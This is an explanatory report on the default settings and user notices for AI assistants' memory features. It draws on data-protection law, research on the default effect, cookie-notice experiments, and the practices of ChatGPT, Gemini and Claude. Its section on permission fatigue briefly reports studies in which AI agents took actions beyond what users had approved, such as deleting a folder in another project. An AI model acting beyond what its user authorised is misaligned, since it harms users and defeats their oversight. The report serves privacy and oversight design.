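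No regulator appears to have penalised a company specifically over assistant memory. The closest precedent is probably the €5 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed in April 2025 on Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The authority found that Luka had not properly identified the legal basis for the various things it did with users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had no effective age checks. Companies that name one legal basis for "the service" without working out which operations it covers could face similar findings. The decision does not settle whether legitimate interests can be the legal basis for storing a memory the user did not request.

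The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) generally lets a business collect personal information without consent if it gives notice at or before collection. Consumers can then object to certain uses, for example by telling a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information. Information that the business uses without trying to infer characteristics about them is exempt from this right, but a profile meant to describe the user is unlikely to qualify for that exemption. Loomba and Leong add that the CCPA treats inferences used for profiling as personal information and gives people a right to correct inaccurate data.

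Where California does require consent, its definition is close to the European one and in places more explicit. Consent does not include accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up, or agreeing through dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or obstruct users against their own interests. A Californian who mentions an antidepressant while asking for recipes is entitled to notice and some ways to object, while in the EU the assistant should ask the user before saving that information.

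## Choosing the default setting

Research on other kinds of settings suggests that most people will leave a memory switch at its default. The company that chooses the default therefore largely decides which users the assistant remembers, including users who never learn that the switch exists.

### Why people stick with defaults

The default effect is the rise in an option's uptake caused by making it the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier framework that attributes the effect to ease, endorsement and endowment. If ease were the only cause, one might expect a tiny effect where changing a setting takes a few taps.

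The most obvious reason people keep a default is that doing so takes no work. Changing it means finding the setting, understanding it and deciding what to choose. For a memory switch, each of these steps probably takes more effort than tapping the switch.

Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. If memory is already on, a first-time user may assume that the company knows its product and has picked what suits most people. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found evidence for this in US workplace pensions, known as 401(k) plans. When one company began enrolling new staff automatically and putting their money into a default fund, employees not affected by the change also moved their money towards that fund. Laziness cannot explain this, because these employees had to act to get the default. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues,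 cites the finding.

Endowment means that people judge any change as a gain or a loss relative to their current state, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains. Someone who has had memory on for six months will think of switching it off as losing an assistant that knows them. To someone who has never had it on, switching it on may feel like giving up some privacy. The two could have identical preferences and still both keep their current setting.

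A company can make the setting easier to change by putting the switch on the first screen, but new users will still take the default as a recommendation.

### How large the effect is

In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default (people have the option unless they decline it) with an opt-in default (they have it only if they choose it). One dataset supplied 41,952 of those people.

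The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

The results varied widely around that average. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the opposite effect. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the studies were evidently measuring effects of quite different sizes. A product team therefore cannot use the 27 points to predict the effect of its own default.

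Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions, such as buying a product or service, and probably smaller ones on environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people have weaker preferences about products. An assistant's memory is a product feature that many users have no settled opinion about, so it seems closer to the consumer cases.

Two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three causes. Effects were larger in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, though the endowment result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Ease made no measurable difference, but effort may still matter because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and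 later required a notarised statement.

Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Users who distrust an AI company may therefore override its default setting more often, if they know the setting exists.

### Organ donation and pensions

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the most famous evidence on defaults in 2003, a comparison of European organ-donor registers. In four countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were registered donors. In seven where the law presumed consent, the figure was between 86% and almost 100%. Germany, which was opt-in, had 12%, and neighbouring Austria, which was opt-out, had 99.98%.

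Countries differ in many ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate. When the default was to be one, 82% stayed donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to donate. The opt-out default came close to what people chose when asked, while the opt-in default lowered the share of donors. The opposite could be true for an AI assistant's memory, since the default effect alone doesn't show which default is closer to what people want.

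Information had surprisingly little effect on organ donor registers. In 1998 the Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register a decision about donation, but the effective consent rate did not change. This is discouraging for a company that plans to leave memory on and rely on an email to tell users about it.

Defaults also change actual donations much less than they change registrations. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) concludes from several kinds of evidence that presumed consent does increase donation and transplantation, but is one factor among many. Families can object and doctors can hesitate, so a default on a register doesn't always decide what happens. By contrast,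 when an assistant's memory is on by default, the assistant starts saving information without any third party stepping in.

Pensions are a better guide in that respect, because the default directly moves money. In Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of a US company, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on this and later studies, estimate that it can raise participation by more than fifty percentage points. About three-quarters of the people enrolled automatically kept, at least at first, both the savings rate and the fund the company had picked.

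Some of the effect fades, but slowly. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) reports on three firms where more than 85% of employees participated under automatic enrolment, however long they had worked there. Without automatic enrolment, participation was 26% to 43% after six months and 57% to 69% after three years. Many employees who hadn't joined had apparently just not got round to it, rather than deciding against it.

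A user who puts off deciding whether to use memory has to repeat things for a few months if the default is off. If the default is on, the assistant writes notes during those months, and a user who then switches memory off still has to deal with the saved notes.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any option or alter its price much. Other nudges include reminders, clearer labels and comparisons with the neighbours. In recent years researchers have argued fiercely about whether nudges work, and anyone who cites the default effect should know how well it held up in that debate.

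Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found a small to medium average effect, d = 0.43 in the corrected version of their paper. Defaults had a larger effect than average, d = 0.62 in the version first published. They also found signs of publication bias, where studies with positive results are more likely to be published, which would make these averages too high.

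Two replies in the same journal tried to correct for this. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several correction methods and got an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three methods and got between −0.01 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarised a review that pools 14 earlier meta-analyses. The review's corrected average was also indistinguishable from zero, and it rated most of the meta-analyses low or critically low in quality.

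Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that the averages are meaningless with or without the correction, because the studies have so little in common. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects that the correction models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, although about 91% of the observed effects are positive. A model that centres this curve near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Using a method without the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index estimates that about seven in ten of the significant positive findings would be significant again in an exact repeat.

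None of the reanalyses isolates defaults. The closest category in Maier and colleagues' reanalysis is "structure", which also includes changes to the range of options and to the effort they require. Its corrected average effect was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and the data were about as compatible with no effect as with some effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the odds in favour of an effect rose to roughly three to one. In both analyses, structure did better than information or reminders, whose corrected averages were practically nil.

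Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few exceptions from which they would still expect large and consistent effects. This carries some weight because they are critics, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis for it, so it is not independent support. One of the meta-analysis's own checks for publication bias suggested that large effects were missing and that the true average might be 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

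The pension research is stronger evidence for default effects. It uses company records of what thousands of employees did with their own money, and the gaps are too wide for selective publication to plausibly explain, though journals may still have preferred firms with the most striking results. It seems safe to expect that a memory default will sway many users, but not to predict how many. Even estimates restricted to defaults are imprecise. One later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, puts the effect at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

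There is little evidence about defaults for privacy settings. Only 4 of the 84 nudges in *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a review and meta-analysis, were defaults. The cookie-notice experiments by Utz and colleagues, described in the next section, are probably the closest parallel to a memory prompt.

### On, off, ask or split

A company has four options. It can turn memory on for everyone and let people opt out, or leave it off and let them opt in. It can use an active choice, which has no default and requires the user to pick an option to continue. Or it can set different defaults for different kinds of information, for example saving cooking preferences automatically but not medication.

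The best evidence on active choice comes from an unintended experiment at a large US financial company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The form was part of a packet of paperwork, and only about 5% of employees failed to return it. The company then moved to a telephone system, in which employees had to call to join and those who did nothing stayed out.

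Carroll and colleagues compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to choose, with those hired in the same months of 1998. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher in the 1997 group. On average, that group also immediately chose savings rates that the 1998 group took up to thirty months to reach. This suggests that the form did not push people into choices they would later regret. The comparison isn't perfect, because the switch from paper to telephone and several changes to the plan happened at the same time. Most of those changes made the plan more attractive, which if anything should have reduced the gap.

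A reminder is a much weaker tool than a required answer. Carroll and colleagues also looked at a survey about retirement saving that researchers had mailed to 1,503 employees of another company who were not enrolled in its retirement plan. The 123 who filled it in had certainly thought about their pension, but 3.3% of them enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who never replied.

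To work out when a company should force a choice, Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model. A worker's ideal savings rate is s and the default is d. For as long as the worker stays at the default, each period brings a loss

L = κ(s − d)²

where κ sets how much a mismatch hurts. Opting out takes effort, and the effort varies from one period to the next, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet week. But people also give too much weight to effort today compared with benefits later, and so they wait too long.

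Suppose the worker opts out in any given month with probability p, at an average effort of e. The expected total loss φ then satisfies φ = pe + (1 − p)(L + φ), which works out as

φ = e + L(1 − p)/p

If p is one in ten, the worker can expect nine months of mismatch before acting. Forcing a choice on the first day removes those nine months, but it may make the worker decide at a bad moment.

As a result, the people who lose most are often those whose preferences differ moderately from the default, because it bothers them but not enough to make them change it. People with a severe mismatch change the setting immediately, while a trivial mismatch does little harm even if they wait. With memory, for example, a user might find it slightly creepy when an assistant brings up an old conversation, mean to look into it and never do so.

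In the model, active choice is best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. If they mostly want the same thing, a default that suits the majority is better. There is also a case for what the paper calls an offset default, which suits people at one end of the range and is so wrong for people at the other end that they change it straight away. "Off" may work like this for memory. Users who would benefit a lot from memory have to keep retyping details such as a nut allergy, which regularly prompts them to look for the setting. If memory is on by default, users who would object to a saved note get no such prompt, because they often have no sign that the note exists.

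The model also assumes that people know what they want better than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think this is true of how much to save but not of which funds to buy, and conclude that defaults are better than forced choices when people have poor financial knowledge. They suggest asking employees to choose a savings rate but giving them a default fund. An assistant could similarly ask people whether they want it to remember information about their health, which most can answer, but use a cautious default for when those notes expire, since few could say whether six months or eighteen would suit them better.

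Novice users know so little that they need a good default, but that doesn't mean it should be "on". In the model, defaults are set by a benevolent planner who only wants workers to be better off. An AI company has its own interest in memory, which makes its product harder to leave and, in ChatGPT's case, can help choose advertisements. Users who know little are also less likely to notice when a default serves the company rather than them.

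### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows what the choice between "on" and "off" depends on. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 users would refuse memory if asked and the other 60 would accept it. If memory is on by default and 10% of the 40 find the switch and turn it off, 36 people are left with memory they do not want. If it is off by default and 20% of the 60 turn it on, 48 people are left without memory they do want. A larger share of the second group changes the setting because people notice having to repeat themselves.

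On a simple count of mistakes, "on" wins by 36 to 48. But an unwanted memory and a missed benefit need not be equally bad. If an unwanted memory costs U and a missed benefit costs M, "off" is better when 36U is greater than 48M, which means when U is more than 1.33 times M. More generally, if r is the share who would refuse, a the share of those who switch memory off and b the share of the others who switch it on, "off" is better when

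U/M > (1 − r)(1 − b) / r(1 − a)

The right default depends on the kind of information. In the table, the switching rates stay the same and only the share of people who would refuse varies.

| What the assistant would remember | Would refuse if asked | Unwanted memory under "on" | Missed memory under "off" | "Off" is better if U/M exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking preferences | 15% | 13.5% | 68% | 5.04 |
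| Everything, with one switch | 40% | 36% | 48% | 1.33 |
| Health | 70% | 63% | 24% | 0.38 |

For cooking preferences, "off" is the better default only if an unwanted note is at least about five times as bad as a missed one, which is hard to believe of a note like "User likes short recipes." For health, "off" is better even if an unwanted note is only half as bad as a missed one, and it is probably a good deal worse than that. A note about an antidepressant can appear while the user is drafting a job application with a colleague looking on. Even if only 40% of people would refuse a health memory, "on" would do more than three times as much harm as "off" if an unwanted note were five times as bad as a missed one.

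Allergies are an awkward exception because they are health data, but forgetting one could do real harm. This is a good argument for asking users whether to save health notes when they come up, instead of silently never saving them. In the EU, the calculation matters less for such notes, since a company needs explicit consent for them anyway and Article 25 of the GDPR limits what it may do by default.

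The same calculation can include active choice, which requires every user to answer. In the version with one switch, where the two mistakes are treated as equally bad, active choice leads to 10 mistakes per 100 users if 10% answer wrongly, compared with 36 if the default is "on" and 48 if it is "off". Asking is then the best option as long as the nuisance of one question is less than about a quarter as bad as a mistake, which seems likely for a question asked once. If people don't understand the question and answer at random, there are 50 mistakes, more than under either default. Even if answering is no trouble, active choice is worse than defaulting to "on" once more than 36% of answers are wrong. The case for asking novice users therefore depends on whether they understand the question.

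A clear notice would also strengthen the case for "on". If it led half of the unwilling users to switch memory off, instead of a tenth, "on" would leave 20 people with unwanted memory, and "off" would be better only if an unwanted memory did more than 2.4 times as much harm as a missed benefit.

This has two problems in practice. Averages hide the few people for whom a saved note could be disastrous, such as someone who shares a device with an abusive partner. Whether people "would refuse if asked" is also hard to measure, because many have no opinion until someone asks, and then the wording influences their answer. A company can learn more by randomising the default for a sample of users (see "Testing whether a disclosure works").

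### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do

In June 2025, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a lighter version of the feature that draws on past conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that it came on automatically for anyone who already had memory switched on, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where users saw a prompt before it came on. OpenAI had excluded those countries when it released the full version to paying subscribers in April.

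OpenAI therefore ran the same feature under two defaults at the same time. Its uptake figures for the two groups would help replace the invented numbers above with real ones, although Europeans may feel differently about privacy than other users. The European prompt may not have required an active choice. If users could close it and carry on, the default was still "off", and the prompt made the option to change it more visible.

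Gemini draws on users' past chats by default. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, which announces the feature for all users in Canada after an earlier launch for paying subscribers, says this is "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses" and that users can turn the setting off at any time. Its examples are a birthday party based on a favourite comic-book character and ideas for a YouTube channel about Japanese culture. Few people would object to an assistant remembering either, but the announcement describes one switch for all past chats, which may also include a question about a miscarriage or a debt.

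When Anthropic brought memory to Claude's individual subscribers in October 2025, they had to turn it on. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that memory is now on by default for individual users, including those who don't pay. Anthropic gives no reason for the new default in the announcement, but promises "less re-explaining and more picking up where you left off" now that chat shares its memory with Claude Cowork, where users hand over tasks such as drafting an update for a manager. Claude now adds to memory during a conversation instead of summarising afterwards, so a new deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next.

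At the same time, Anthropic created a separate setting for sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity, which Claude does not store by default. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the first time Claude leaves out something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn sensitive topics on. After that, a notice appears every time Claude saves one. Old versions of the mobile app cannot display this notice, so Claude does not save sensitive topics there at all. That is a sensible rule for any assistant, because it allows saving only when the user can find out about it.

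Some details stay out of memory even if the user asks to save them, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Anthropic has evidently decided that no benefit to the user is worth the risk of storing them.

| Assistant | Starting position | Sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free users, June 2025 | On for those with memory enabled; in Europe, users saw a prompt first | No separate default reported |
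| Gemini, Canadian announcement | On | No separate default announced |
| Claude, individual users, November 2026 | On | Off until the user turns them on |

Of the three arrangements, Claude's is closest to the default the calculation supports. In the recipe case, Claude would leave out the antidepressant and tell the user that they can choose to include such things. But one switch covers every sensitive topic, so a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy (Anthropic's own example) must also allow it to store notes on politics and religion. The explanatory notice appears only once, so someone who dismisses it over an antidepressant may not see it again when they later mention a nut allergy. The arrangement also depends on Claude recognising sensitive topics, which GPT-4o did unreliably in the Dash study.

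The general objection to "on" applies to all three companies. All three point out that users can switch memory off, but the pension research suggests that many people who would prefer a different setting will never change it. Defaulting to "on" also makes memory less visible. On the web, a Claude chat shows a crossed-out icon beside its title when memory is off, but nothing when memory is on, as it ordinarily is.

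The companies can fairly reply that if memory were off by default, people who never open the settings would miss out, and that these are often the novices it could help most. Many employees who stayed out of their pension plans under the old system did want to save. It is an open question whether memory resembles a pension in this respect. Almost everyone needs money in old age, but it is less clear that almost everyone wants a chatbot to store details such as who their manager is.

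### Changing a default later

When products and their defaults change, a company has to decide what an old setting means for a new feature. In an opt-in system, a user with memory off may have refused it or may never have seen the switch, and the setting looks the same either way. An active choice leaves a record, so a company that asked everyone at the start knows whose refusal it has to respect.

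Anthropic, for example, bases the default for memory in workplace accounts on when the organisation was created. In most organisations created on or after October 31, 2026, memory starts on for each member, unless that person has previously turned it off with the same account. In older organisations, it stays off until the member turns it on. The default therefore doesn't change for people who have already joined.

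OpenAI did something similar for refusals in April 2025, when it excluded people who had opted out of memory from the new use of past chats. It was less careful about whether people had agreed. In June, outside Europe, having memory switched on was enough to start the new feature, although many users had accepted that default by doing nothing, and it had covered only a short list of notes. When a new feature remembers much more than the old one, the company should ask again, or at least make sure that users notice the change.

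## Choosing when to notify users and how prominently

A company can publish a fact about memory that its users never take into account. Someone might read all of OpenAI's help page and not think of it three weeks later, while typing a question about dinner. Some of the best evidence that people can have information without using it comes from a supermarket.

### Information that people have but don't use

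Most US shops leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket, showing the price including the 7.375% tax. Sales of those products fell by about 8% compared with untagged toiletries in the same aisles and toiletries in two similar shops nearby.

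Chetty and colleagues then estimated how much of the tax shoppers had been ignoring. The answer depends on the price elasticity ε, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%:

share of the tax ignored = fall in sales / (ε × ln(1 + tax rate))

For these products, ε lies between 1 and 1.5. If ε is 1.5, people who had ignored the tax completely would have bought about 10.7% less once they saw it, so an 8% fall means they had ignored roughly three-quarters of it. If ε is 1, the same fall means they had ignored all of it.

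The shoppers knew about the tax but didn't use this knowledge while looking at a price tag. When people were asked in a separate survey whether each of eight products was taxed, the median person got seven right.

Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of new tags might have discouraged shoppers for other reasons, so they also studied beer, which US states tax in two ways. Between 1970 and 2003, increases in the tax included in the shelf price cut beer consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in the tax added at checkout. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, later found the same average underreaction to taxes added at checkout among 2,998 online shoppers.

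So even if a survey found that most users know about the assistant's memory, they might not think about it when they mention a medication. The comparison is limited because shoppers saw the tags before deciding what to buy, whereas users see a "Memory updated" label only after typing the remark. The label can then only help them delete the note or be more careful next time.

Novice users also often don't know how memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about memory in ChatGPT and similar assistants. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within one chat window. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. A notice to these users has to explain the feature as well as remind them of it, and "Saved for future chats" does this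 better than "Memory updated".

### The parts of a notice

Florian Schaub, Rebecca Balebako, Adam Durity and Lorrie Cranor classified the possible designs for privacy notices in a 2015 paper, *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*. Schaub's 2019 slides list the options under four headings.

| Choice | Options | Example for an assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At setup, just in time, depending on context, periodic, persistent, on demand | A line when the assistant saves a note, or a monthly summary |
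| Channel | Primary, secondary, public | A message in the chat, or an email |
| Form | Visual, auditory, haptic (felt by touch), machine-readable | An icon, a chime or a vibration |
| Control | Blocking, non-blocking, decoupled | A box that the user must answer, a label they can ignore, or a switch in the settings |

A glossary from UFSC, a Brazilian university, defines three channels for delivering notices. The primary channel is the device or platform the person is already using. A secondary channel helps when that device is too limited, as when a smart speaker without a screen sends the notice to its owner's phone. Public notices, such as signs about video surveillance, are for people who are only nearby. A kitchen speaker would need something similar for dinner guests.

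In these terms, the "Memory updated" label of 2024 was a visual, just-in-time notice in the primary channel, and it did not stop the user from continuing. A privacy policy shown at sign-up is a setup notice, and its controls are usually elsewhere.

An assistant can wait for permission to save a memory without making the user wait too. If a user asks for recipes and mentions taking an antidepressant, the assistant could show the recipes at once and save a note about the antidepressant only if the user agrees. The user can then carry on cooking, and the assistant saves nothing if they ignore the question. A box that hides the recipes until the user decides would interrupt them unnecessarily.

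Some notices work through the experience of using a product and don't need to be read. Calo (2012) calls these "visceral" in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*. His examples include a phone camera that makes a shutter sound to alert people nearby that someone is taking a photo, and a website that adopts a more formal style wherever it collects personal information. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011) adds the example of artificial engine noise for otherwise silent electric cars.

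An assistant could show a notepad beside the chat that fills up as it saves information. This would suit novices, who could see that the assistant keeps something without needing to know the word "memory". At present, using an assistant tends to suggest that nothing is kept, because a friendly chat feels like a passing conversation. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which humanlike presentation encourages people to overshare.

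A shutter sound reveals only that someone has taken a photo. A chime after each save would sound the same whether the assistant had saved a favourite soup or an antidepressant, and users would probably stop noticing it. Visceral notice, such as these sounds, works best for telling people that recording is going on, but a company still needs words to tell them what the assistant has recorded.

### Position, ticked boxes and wording

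The largest field experiments on these choices concern cookie notices, the boxes where websites ask to store small tracking files on a visitor's device. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the notice on a German shopping site from November 2018 to March 2019 and recorded what 82,890 visitors did.

The first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, showed the same notice with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons in six positions. In the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked something on the notice, compared with 9.6% for a thin bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a thin bar across the top. Bars were still the standard design. In a sample of 1,000 real notices, 58% were at the bottom of the screen and 27% at the top.

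Utz and colleagues suspect that the corner box drew more responses because it covered text that people wanted to read, while the top bar mostly covered a logo. The difference between screen sizes is consistent with this explanation. Only 5.5% of visitors with large screens responded, compared with 25.6% of those with smaller screens, where a notice hides more of the page.

The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, varied the number of options and whether the site had already selected them. When the boxes for all types of cookie started ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did, though between 1% and 4% ticked at least one. Highlighting an "Accept" button in colour raised clicks on it from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices.

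To see whether this held elsewhere, Utz and colleagues obtained data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to other websites. Among roughly three million recorded choices on 2,000 sites, 98.8% accepted everything when the boxes started out ticked and 5.6% when they started out empty. The size of the effect differs between sites, but in both datasets the starting position mattered enormously. A company that counts "yes" clicks on a pre-ticked notice therefore learns very little about what users noticed. ("Spotting disclosures that mislead" covers notices designed to exploit this.)

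The third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, tested wording. Some notices stated that the site "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data", with or without a link to the privacy policy. Slightly more people made a choice when the notice mentioned cookies. The link had no significant effect. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for the wording, compared with 0.31 for the notice's position in the first experiment.

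Wording may matter more than the experiment suggests, because the experiment changed only one phrase and measured clicks, which are a poor guide to understanding. Of 61 survey respondents who had clicked on a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them and 13 said they did so out of habit. Of 49 who hadn't clicked, 20 said they had never seen it. The 37.1% therefore includes many people who only wanted the notice off their screen.

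Assistant users may be easier to notify than the shop's visitors. About 85% of those visitors normally left within ten seconds, whereas someone planning a week of dinners with an assistant stays for several minutes and is already reading. A notice near the message box, where users look before typing, would probably reach many of them without covering anything. Utz and colleagues could not test notices that blocked the page because the shop's owner objected, and an assistant company might also hesitate to use them.

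### Habituation and its cost

Prominent notices work partly because they are rare. People pay less attention to a notice they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a research review, concludes that users routinely ignore both privacy notices and security warnings in laboratory and field studies. People also learn what a consent box looks like and accept the next one that resembles it.

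AI agents have recently made the problem worse. An agent that edits files or sends emails often asks its user for permission first, and a long task can involve dozens of requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) questioned 16 people who use agents. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

The group was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and these were answers to screening questions. When the same people later used a conventional permission box in the experiment, they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of decisions. People probably choose it when they are tired of being asked, and not every time.

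"Always Allow" also silences later prompts that the user would have wanted. In 50 real work sessions, Li and colleagues found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had originally approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. With "Always Allow" on, the user would not have seen a prompt for any of them. A "Don't show again" button on a memory notice carries the same risk, because a user who clicks it when the assistant saves a soup recipe won't see the notice when it later saves a diagnosis.

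Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Almost half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, though they may overestimate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That rate could reflect inattention, or an agent that mostly asks for reasonable things.

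In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these answers are accurate, people focus on risky or surprising requests. A company can help them do this by sending fewer low-risk, expected ones.

Fuller notices improve understanding, but they take time to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt describing only the next step, they approved 55.0% of the actions that broke instructions and answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly. With a screen that restated the instructions, listed the relevant history and gave the overall consequence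 in one sentence, they approved 24.2% and answered 81.7% correctly.

The median decision took 33.2 seconds with that screen and 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a plain log with the same facts in chronological order did nearly as well (32.5% and 76.7%). The remaining difference could be due to chance. Half a minute is reasonable for a decision about a health record, but people are unlikely to spend that long on every saved preference.

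### How many notices would users see?

Data from the Dash audit give a rough sense of how many notices users would receive. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for the 65 people who had any, so a notice for every save would have meant about 32 per person. Notices only for special-category data, which made up 7% of entries, would have meant about 2. Notices for all personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes names and jobs, would have meant about 9.

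These averages cover histories of different lengths, and some people had many more. Only about half the participants had any sensitive entries. If that figure, 54%, refers to those 65 people, those with sensitive entries would have seen about four notices each on average, and the others none.

Whether 32 is too many depends on how fast attention fades. Suppose that a user reads the first notice for certain and that each notice lowers the chance of reading the next by a fixed proportion, so that the chance is multiplied by q each time. Over n notices, the average share that the user reads is

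(1 − qⁿ) / (n(1 − q))

If q is 0.9, an invented figure, the user reads on average about 30% of 32 notices. If two of the 32, placed at random, concern sensitive notes, the user reads an average of 0.6 of those two. If the assistant announces only those two, the user reads an average of 1.9.

The full set still teaches the user more about how memory works, because the user reads about ten notices in total. And if attention fades slowly, with q at 0.99, the user reads 86% of the 32 notices and there is little reason to hold any back. The case for selective notices therefore depends on habituation being fairly strong. The permission-prompt studies suggest that it is, but the people in them face far more than 32 requests. A company could measure q for its own notices by checking whether users can recall the tenth as well as the first.

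### A rule with three levels

The value of a notice also depends on what it announces. Let p be the chance that the user neither expects the action nor wants it, and h the harm it would do if nobody corrected it. Let r be the share of that harm that the user could still prevent by finding out later, from a list of saved notes for example. If c is the cost of the notice, including the attention it takes away from later ones, then a notice at the time is worthwhile when

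p × h × (1 − r) > c

Surprise raises p, sensitivity raises h, and reversibility raises r. A preference for short recipes is low on surprise and sensitivity and high on reversibility, so the notice isn't worth showing. The note about the antidepressant scores high on harm. It is also less reversible than it looks, because the user can delete it with one tap but can't make a colleague who saw it on the screen forget it.

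Asking first takes more effort from the user than a notice does, but it protects people who don't read the message, provided the assistant saves nothing until they answer. A user who overlooks a notice still has a note on file. Asking is therefore better when the possible harm is large.

| What the assistant is about to do | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Save something sensitive, or do something the user can't undo | A question, with no action until they answer | "User takes an antidepressant" |
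| Save something less sensitive that would probably surprise the user | A line in the chat at the time, with an undo button | "User is looking for a new job", inferred from questions about CVs |
| Save anything else | An entry in a list, and a mention in an occasional summary | "User likes short recipes" |

Software has to estimate surprise from indirect signs. An entry is more likely to surprise a user if the assistant inferred it, if it replaces an earlier entry, or if it comes from a conversation on another topic. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to know "what memory was replaced", and another wanted to see what the assistant had inferred and be able to delete it. The first save should get a one-line notice whatever it contains, because new users don't yet know that the assistant saves things.

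In the Dash audit, GPT-4o rated 23% of entries as inferences or as poorly supported by what the user had written. If the assistant showed a one-line notice only for those entries, about seven per person, and kept the two questions about sensitive data, each user would see at most about nine messages instead of 32.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter design in which every memory stays "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. This gives users the most control but requires 32 decisions per person, and they acknowledge that more control can bring more fatigue. Holding only the sensitive entries for approval keeps most of the protection.

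### Misclassified notes and harmless facts that add up

The rule depends on software recognising sensitive notes, which GPT-4o did unreliably in the Dash study. A filter will therefore miss some sensitive notes and flag some ordinary ones, and both mistakes matter.

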